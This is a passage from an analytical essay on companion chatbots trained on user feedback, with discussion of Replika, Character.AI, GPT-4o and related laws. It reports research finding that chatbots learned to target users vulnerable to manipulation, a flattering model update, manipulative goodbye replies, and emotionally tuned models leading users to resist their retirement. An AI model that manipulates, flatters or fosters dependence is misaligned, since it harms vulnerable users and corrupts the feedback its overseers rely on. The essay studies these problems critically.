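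Waiting a month to measure satisfaction could also make things worse. Williams and colleagues cite earlier arguments that systems trained on long-term outcomes have more opportunity to influence the people who judge them. They tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training was too unstable to settle the question. The effect of waiting probably depends largely on what the company measures. Measuring whether Ruth still uses the app rewards any reply that makes leaving harder, while asking whether she is glad she spent those evenings there at least lets her say that she isn't.

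Companies could also limit how much of the data any one user supplies. Meta's published limit applies to characters, not users, so one person could still supply a lot of data by talking to many characters. Counting every user equally would reduce attached users' influence on how the chatbot treats everyone else. It wouldn't stop the chatbot from learning to treat attached users differently, because in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to single out users vulnerable to manipulation even when they made up only 2% of all users.

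Feedback from paid annotators is less likely to teach a model this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It therefore can't learn that a particular sort of person likes to be told they were missed. Meta uses annotators for its main reward, but some of them chat with the characters before choosing between replies, and Williams and colleagues warn that such conversations can reveal information about the annotator.

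A more drastic option is to leave emotional conversations out of the reward data. Chai, Meta and OpenAI don't describe doing this in their accounts. A general assistant would lose fairly little data, but a companion app would lose much of its data, and its chatbot would still need another way to learn how to answer a user in distress. Clinicians could write examples, or the company could train the chatbot on written principles. Leaving these conversations out might not be enough, because Williams and colleagues found that bad behavior learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another.

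A company can also unintentionally train its model on too many romantic conversations. Meta wanted to train its chatbot on difficult conversations, and at first identified them by their low reward scores. But long conversations tended to score lower whatever their difficulty, so this method included four times too many role-play and romantic ones. Nie and colleagues switched to selecting conversations where the reward model gave the candidate replies very different scores.

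Meta's engineers already use a method that could detect some of these problems with little effort. They check whether features such as emojis or stock phrases are more common in the replies that annotators choose than in those they reject. A companion company could run the same check on "I missed you" or claims to have feelings. If attached users chose such replies far more often than other users did, the company would have direct evidence about the first step of the loop. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for checking replies include length, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not emotional reliance.

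### Testing for emotional reliance before release

In May 2025, OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its release process. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when user tests looked good. These changes would have addressed its mistake in April, provided the company acted on the test results.

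A test can detect the targeting that Williams and colleagues found only if it includes the kind of user being targeted. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes such a test, in which one language model plays a user who becomes steadily more involved with the chatbot being tested. For attachment, the simulated user first appreciates the chatbot for more than its usefulness, later claims a genuine connection with it, and finally treats the relationship as one of the most important in their life. Separate versions test whether the chatbot encourages dependency or goes along with being treated as human.

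The test's gradual build-up is an advantage over single questions, because a chatbot might answer sensibly at first but not after fifty affectionate messages. A scripted user can't become attached, though, so the test measures what the chatbot says, not how it affects people. It could also miss cues that nobody thought to include, like the red armband. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's replies to the same kinds of conversation it was trained on, which outsiders usually can't do.

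Tests with real people could measure how a model affects users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that recorded manipulative behaviour by the model and changes in participants' beliefs and decisions. The experiments, which extend tests Google released with its Gemini 3 Pro model, cover public policy, finance and health, not attachment. But a company could use the same design to test whether a new version of a companion makes people more reluctant to leave it.

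### How companion chatbots reply to vulnerable users

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of deployed chatbots, gives some idea of what users encounter after this training. It analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's general model GPT-4.1. It sorted users' messages by type, such as distress or a request for help, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond with advice, questions, warmth, agreement or pushback.

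When users expressed inner distress, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, and was about 30 percentage points more likely to do so than Replika. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data combined many characters. These comparisons are rough because real users donated the Replika and Character.AI conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study that asked 110 people to chat weekly for four weeks.

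Over those four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask distressed users follow-up questions, by about 8 percentage points a week when the distress was internal. It increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere, and hardly ever challenged them more. The researchers had given it memory of earlier sessions and don't describe any retraining during the study. If there was none, the change must have come from the conversations and the memory, which would mean a chatbot can start to treat a returning user differently without learning from their ratings.

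The findings on attached users are more tentative. Replika gave strongly bonded users more advice about outside troubles than it gave other users (a difference of 28 percentage points), and Character.AI gave them more emotional validation (22 points). Chu and colleagues describe both as accommodation. That seems fair for validation, but giving more advice is less obviously indulgent. GPT-4.1 gave bonded users who asked for help less advice and more warmth. None of these differences remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing, and only 12 conversations came from less bonded Replika users.

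However, with users who had more depression, anxiety and loneliness, Replika asked more questions when they were distressed and agreed less with their beliefs about themselves and the world. This finding is also exploratory and from a small sample, but we wouldn't expect it from a chatbot that had simply learned to please its most vulnerable users.

The audit can't show why the chatbots reply as they do. A Replika user might get more advice because the company trained on attached users' ratings, because of the app's instructions to the model, or because attached users describe their troubles in more detail. Researchers could narrow this down by collecting conversations from the same users before and after a model update, if the company disclosed what it trained the new version on.

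## What companies learn from attached users, and what else corrects them

Companies also use satisfaction data to decide which features to sell, which to withdraw and when to reverse a decision. Replika in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each removed something that attached users valued. Users protested both times, and both companies restored what they had removed for at least some of them. A manager could take either protest as proof that the company had withdrawn a good product or that its users had become dependent on it.

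### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Around the same time, Replika blocked erotic role-play worldwide without warning, though it had sold the feature as part of a subscription. Companions that had exchanged explicit messages with users for years began to answer "let's change the subject".

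*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the Italian order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and then chief executive, denied this and said she wanted to set safety standards, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). On 24 March, the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version.

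It is unclear how many people lost something they used. Replika told Tong that 250,000 of its 2 million users paid. According to De Freitas and colleagues, roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Kuyda later told Rödder (2026), in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, that only a small number of people used Replika that way.

For some of them the loss was severe. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had designated his companion Lily Rose as his wife in the app. He told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self", and that the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving.

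De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used automated classifiers to sort them by tone.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Share mentioning refunds | 0.10% | 3.30% |

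The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so the removal very probably caused this one, although they acknowledge that before-and-after data can't establish that. The posts are a poor guide to how many users suffered. The mental health figures come from 4 posts before the change and 63 after it, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Posts about refunds were five times as common as posts about mental health, and some may have come from customers who weren't attached to their companion but had paid about $70 a year for a feature and lost it.

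The researchers also ran experiments in which companion users imagined an update and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn the old companion. In one experiment with 320 users, those who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to switch back lowered the average to 39 in the first group but raised it to 16 in the second, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

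In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change to their companion or an update that improved it. Those who imagined better language skills reported slightly more mourning than those who imagined no change (21 against 14). Mourning rose to 40 among those who imagined that the improved companion could also talk to thousands of other users and be in love with hundreds of them, even though participants agreed that this version was technically more capable. The updates were imagined, but the results suggest that users can mourn after a change they themselves call an improvement. User protests are therefore weak evidence that a new version is worse, and even weaker evidence that the old one was good for people.

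### What grief does and doesn't show

A user's grief at losing a companion shows that the loss hurts, but not that the relationship was good for them, since people also grieve for partners who treated them badly.

Suppose a company switched off the companions of Ruth and housebound Daniel. In the earlier example, the app raised Daniel's score by 10 points and lowered Ruth's by 10. In the first week after the shutdown, both scores might drop by 20 points, and both users might write furious posts. Three months later, Daniel's score would be 10 points lower than before the shutdown, and Ruth's would be 10 points higher. A manager who read only the first week's posts couldn't tell which of them the app had helped.

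The posts De Freitas and colleagues analyzed cover only the first weeks after the change. Replika then gave long-standing users their old companions back, which was probably kind but removed the best chance of finding out how those users would have fared without them. Users who joined after the cut-off couldn't switch back, but they had barely known the old version, so they are no substitute.

While reading forums about what had happened to Lily Rose, Butterworth met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began texting each other. One case can't show that losing a companion helps people find human company, but it does illustrate how much can change after a user complains.

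The protest also left out people whom the old version had upset. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, the study of Replika reviews, 23 reviews criticised the app's role-play, and one user wrote that the chatbot kept sexualising them after they said they were a minor. Motherboard reported that complaints about unwanted advances went back to 2021. One reviewer wrote that if Replika learns from its conversations, "people have changed this AI into a big pervert".

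So the users who mourned the feature had lost something real, and other users had good reasons to want it gone. Some of the mourners were probably also dependent, but we can't tell from the posts how many. Replika's compromise was fairly sensible given how little the company knew, because it returned the feature to people who already had a relationship to lose without offering it to new users.

### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

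ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some users treated its GPT-4o model as a companion. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February.

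OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By January, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the affected group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from all users, the total included many who couldn't choose the model because they didn't pay. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

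Two studies of the protest found several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. Around two-thirds did neither. Some protesters objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people writing for a public audience may exaggerate their grief.

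Wu covered a longer period, up to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them, so the categories are approximate. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. A post could count towards two of these reasons.

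*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This fits some protesters well, such as a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) who had cried all morning over a model that felt "like a friend of my heart". The same paper quotes an English-speaking user who found that the new version "struggles with reasoning", an ordinary product complaint that may have been correct. Others had built their working methods around GPT-4o, and Lai quotes one who called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". The protest seems to have combined attachment with practical losses that were largely unrelated to attachment.

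OpenAI and the protesters also disagreed about whether it was bad to lose some of GPT-4o's appeal. OpenAI had already withdrawn an April 2025 update to the model because it flattered users. Wu notes that the company then listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. So OpenAI may have been trying to reduce some of what users missed. The protest doesn't show who was right, because we would expect users to protest whether GPT-5 had ended an unhealthy reliance or taken away a healthy comfort.

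The volume of protest also doesn't measure how many people a change affects. Posting peaked around the final retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, when, by OpenAI's count, hardly anyone still used the model. Users had more reason to protest a permanent loss than a temporary one, and those who remained were presumably the most devoted.

The protest still influenced the product. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Adding a setting is better than making the chatbot warmer for everyone, because people who want a plain assistant can have one. But many of the people who turn the warmth up may be prone to dependence, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked for this.

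### Why attached users dominate the feedback

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyal customers are more likely to complain first, because they would rather have the product restored than find another.

Attached users are unusually loyal because leaving the app means leaving the companion. In Wu's data, only 2.3% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Casual users have much less reason to complain, since someone who finds a companion clingy can delete it in a few seconds without telling the company why.

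Suppose one update makes a companion clingier and 50 casual users quietly leave, while another makes it more reserved and 50 attached users each write ten angry posts. If the company's managers pay more attention to the 500 complaints than to the slight dip in retention, they will learn that weakening a bond is dangerous and strengthening one is fairly safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning about the same problem, that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

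The complaints still deserve attention, because they may come from people like Daniel. A company could learn more from them by returning the old version to a random half of the protesters at once and to the rest a month later, with immediate access for anyone in crisis. If those who waited were doing worse than the others at the end of the month, the protesters would have been right that the old version was helping them, as well as that losing it hurt. If those who waited were doing better, the company would have a reason to help people move on instead of restoring the old version permanently.

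### Whether competition corrects the error

There is a reasonable case that companies will fix these problems without outside pressure. Users who regret the time they spend on an app can cancel, and unhappy ones can damage its reputation. Reputation matters to Replika, which gains most of its customers through word of mouth, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The company reversed the 2023 change for existing users within seven weeks.

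Companies can also sell different products to people who want different things. In *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, Kahn (2023) reports that Replika launched a separate app called Blush for romantic and sexual relationships after restricting its main one. By July 2023, Replika claimed 500,000 paying subscribers, twice the number it had given Tong in March. If the two counts are comparable, the dispute did not do lasting harm to its business.

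Kuyda has argued that the business model helps too. She told Kahn that Replika doesn't try to maximise engagement because it earns its money from subscriptions, and she called rivals' efforts to keep users on the app for as long as possible "really dangerous". This is a good argument about time spent on the app, because a subscriber pays the same whether she talks for ten minutes a day or four hours, and longer conversations cost the company more to generate. A company whose app depends on advertising, as MiniMax's Talkie mostly does, has a stronger reason to keep users talking for longer.

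The argument is weaker when applied to attachment, because a company that sells subscriptions needs people to renew, and attached users have a strong reason to. At Replika's monthly price of $19.99, a casual user who cancels after a month brings in about $20, while an attached user who stays for two years brings in about $480, so losing the attached user costs the company as much as losing 24 casual ones.

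Replika has also charged users to designate their companion as a partner or spouse. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasised sexual role-play after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. When Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy ties people more closely to the app, Kuyda replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

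Former users rarely explain why they left, so a company may lose customers to competitors without learning what to change. Some of the harm also falls on people who were never customers. If a user stops seeing a friend, the friend loses something too but can't respond by cancelling a subscription. A parent may not know that a child has an account. Economists call such harms externalities, and competition for customers does little to reduce them.

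Competition probably corrects faults that users notice and dislike, such as a companion that changes overnight. It is much less likely to correct a gradual loss of human contact among users who like the product, because nobody involved in the sale has both the information and the incentive to object.

### What company leaders say about engagement and well-being

Company leaders sometimes criticize engagement as strongly as their opponents do. In a TED talk reported in Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, Kuyda said, "The most important thing is to not focus on engagement." She added that relationships that keep people addicted are almost always unhealthy, yet people praise companion companies for high engagement numbers.

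Her standard is close to the definition of benefit used here. Asked whether people should marry their chatbots, she said it was fine if it made them "happier in the long run" and more connected to other people. Dmytro Klochko, who now runs Replika, says the company aims to help users "flourish in real life", with an AI that nudges them to contact the people they know.

These are good goals, but Replika's measurements don't match them very well. Kuyda told Kahn that the company monitors whether users say they are happier or less lonely after a conversation, but this doesn't measure long-term effects. She also said that Replika tries to nudge users towards real people, which fits poorly with the manipulative replies that researchers later found in the goodbye audit.

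Kuyda would rather leave such matters to companion companies and researchers than to lawmakers. When Rödder asked her about legal regulation, she said "I don't like it" and that all it can really do is ban things. Shared industry standards might work, but a company that adopted them alone could lose its most attached users to competitors in a market where Rödder counts more than 300 companion apps.

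### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against such a relationship, that the relationship led him to withdraw from his family, and that it failed to respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

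Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). The terms weren't immediately available, so we can't say whether they require the company to measure harm or change how it trains its models. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the chatbots caused the harm. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's charity, told the Los Angeles Times that people "must not view this settlement as an ending" (*Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

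In autumn 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. Satisfaction data would have been a poor guide to this decision, because the teenagers most attached to their characters presumably talked the longest and returned most often. Pressure for the change came from people outside the user base, including parents, lawyers and regulators.

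Taking a companion away can be dangerous too. TRT Haber's *Çocukları intihar eden üç aile, yapay zeka şirketine dava açtı* reports a New York lawsuit in which a family says their daughter attempted suicide after they cut off her access to the app. This is an allegation about one child, but it gives companies and parents good reason to plan support before they end such a relationship.

Other cases continue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its products prioritise "engagement over child wellbeing", and released an unredacted version of the complaint on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances behind the conversations in the complaint are unclear, and that the company says it prioritises users' safety. If the case continues, the state may be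 able to obtain internal records of what Character.AI measured and what it knew. Outside researchers almost never see such records, and a settlement could keep them private.

### Government inquiries and laws

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into seven companies whose chatbots might harm young people, including Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Replika or Chai. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm, make money from engagement and use personal information from conversations. These are the right questions for learning what satisfaction data leave out, but an inquiry of this kind only gathers information.

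California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using the app, but legislators removed that part.

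New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. Unlike California's break reminder, New York's reminder applies to adults as well. It would probably do little for Ruth, who already knows that her companion is software.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than either American law. It would have banned companies from designing a service to replace social contact or create dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave a conversation. Companies would also have had to assess how dependent their users were, and get separate consent before training models on users' conversations.

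| | Requires measuring harm | Restricts designs that foster dependence | Limits training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | No, but asks how companies do it | No | No, but asks how companies use conversations |
| California's SB 243 | Only a count of crisis referrals | Break reminders for known minors | No |
| New York's law | No | Reminders that the companion isn't human | No |
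| China's 2025 draft | Assessment of users' emotions and dependence | Yes | Separate consent |

Privacy law can limit training more directly. In February 2023, Italy ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and Rödder reports that Italian authorities fined the company about five million dollars in 2025 for breaking European data protection law. But such laws protect people's control over their information, so a company with valid consent could still train a companion on the ratings of its most attached users.

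The American laws understandably concentrate on crises, which are the most urgent harm and among the easiest to define. Their main weakness is that a companion could comply with every requirement and still slowly replace a user's friends. A count of crisis referrals wouldn't include Ruth if she never mentions suicide.

*New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises proposals by Raedler, Swaroop and Pan for time limits like those in gambling, and for screening users for vulnerability before they can use a companion. Time limits might lead Ruth to spend some evenings with her friends again, but they would also restrict Daniel's main source of company. Screening could exclude him altogether, because a lonely man with a serious illness would look vulnerable on almost any questionnaire.

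The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing the problem, but it has a similar difficulty. Heavy reliance is poor evidence of harm, so a company that assessed only dependence would intervene with Daniel as readily as with Ruth.
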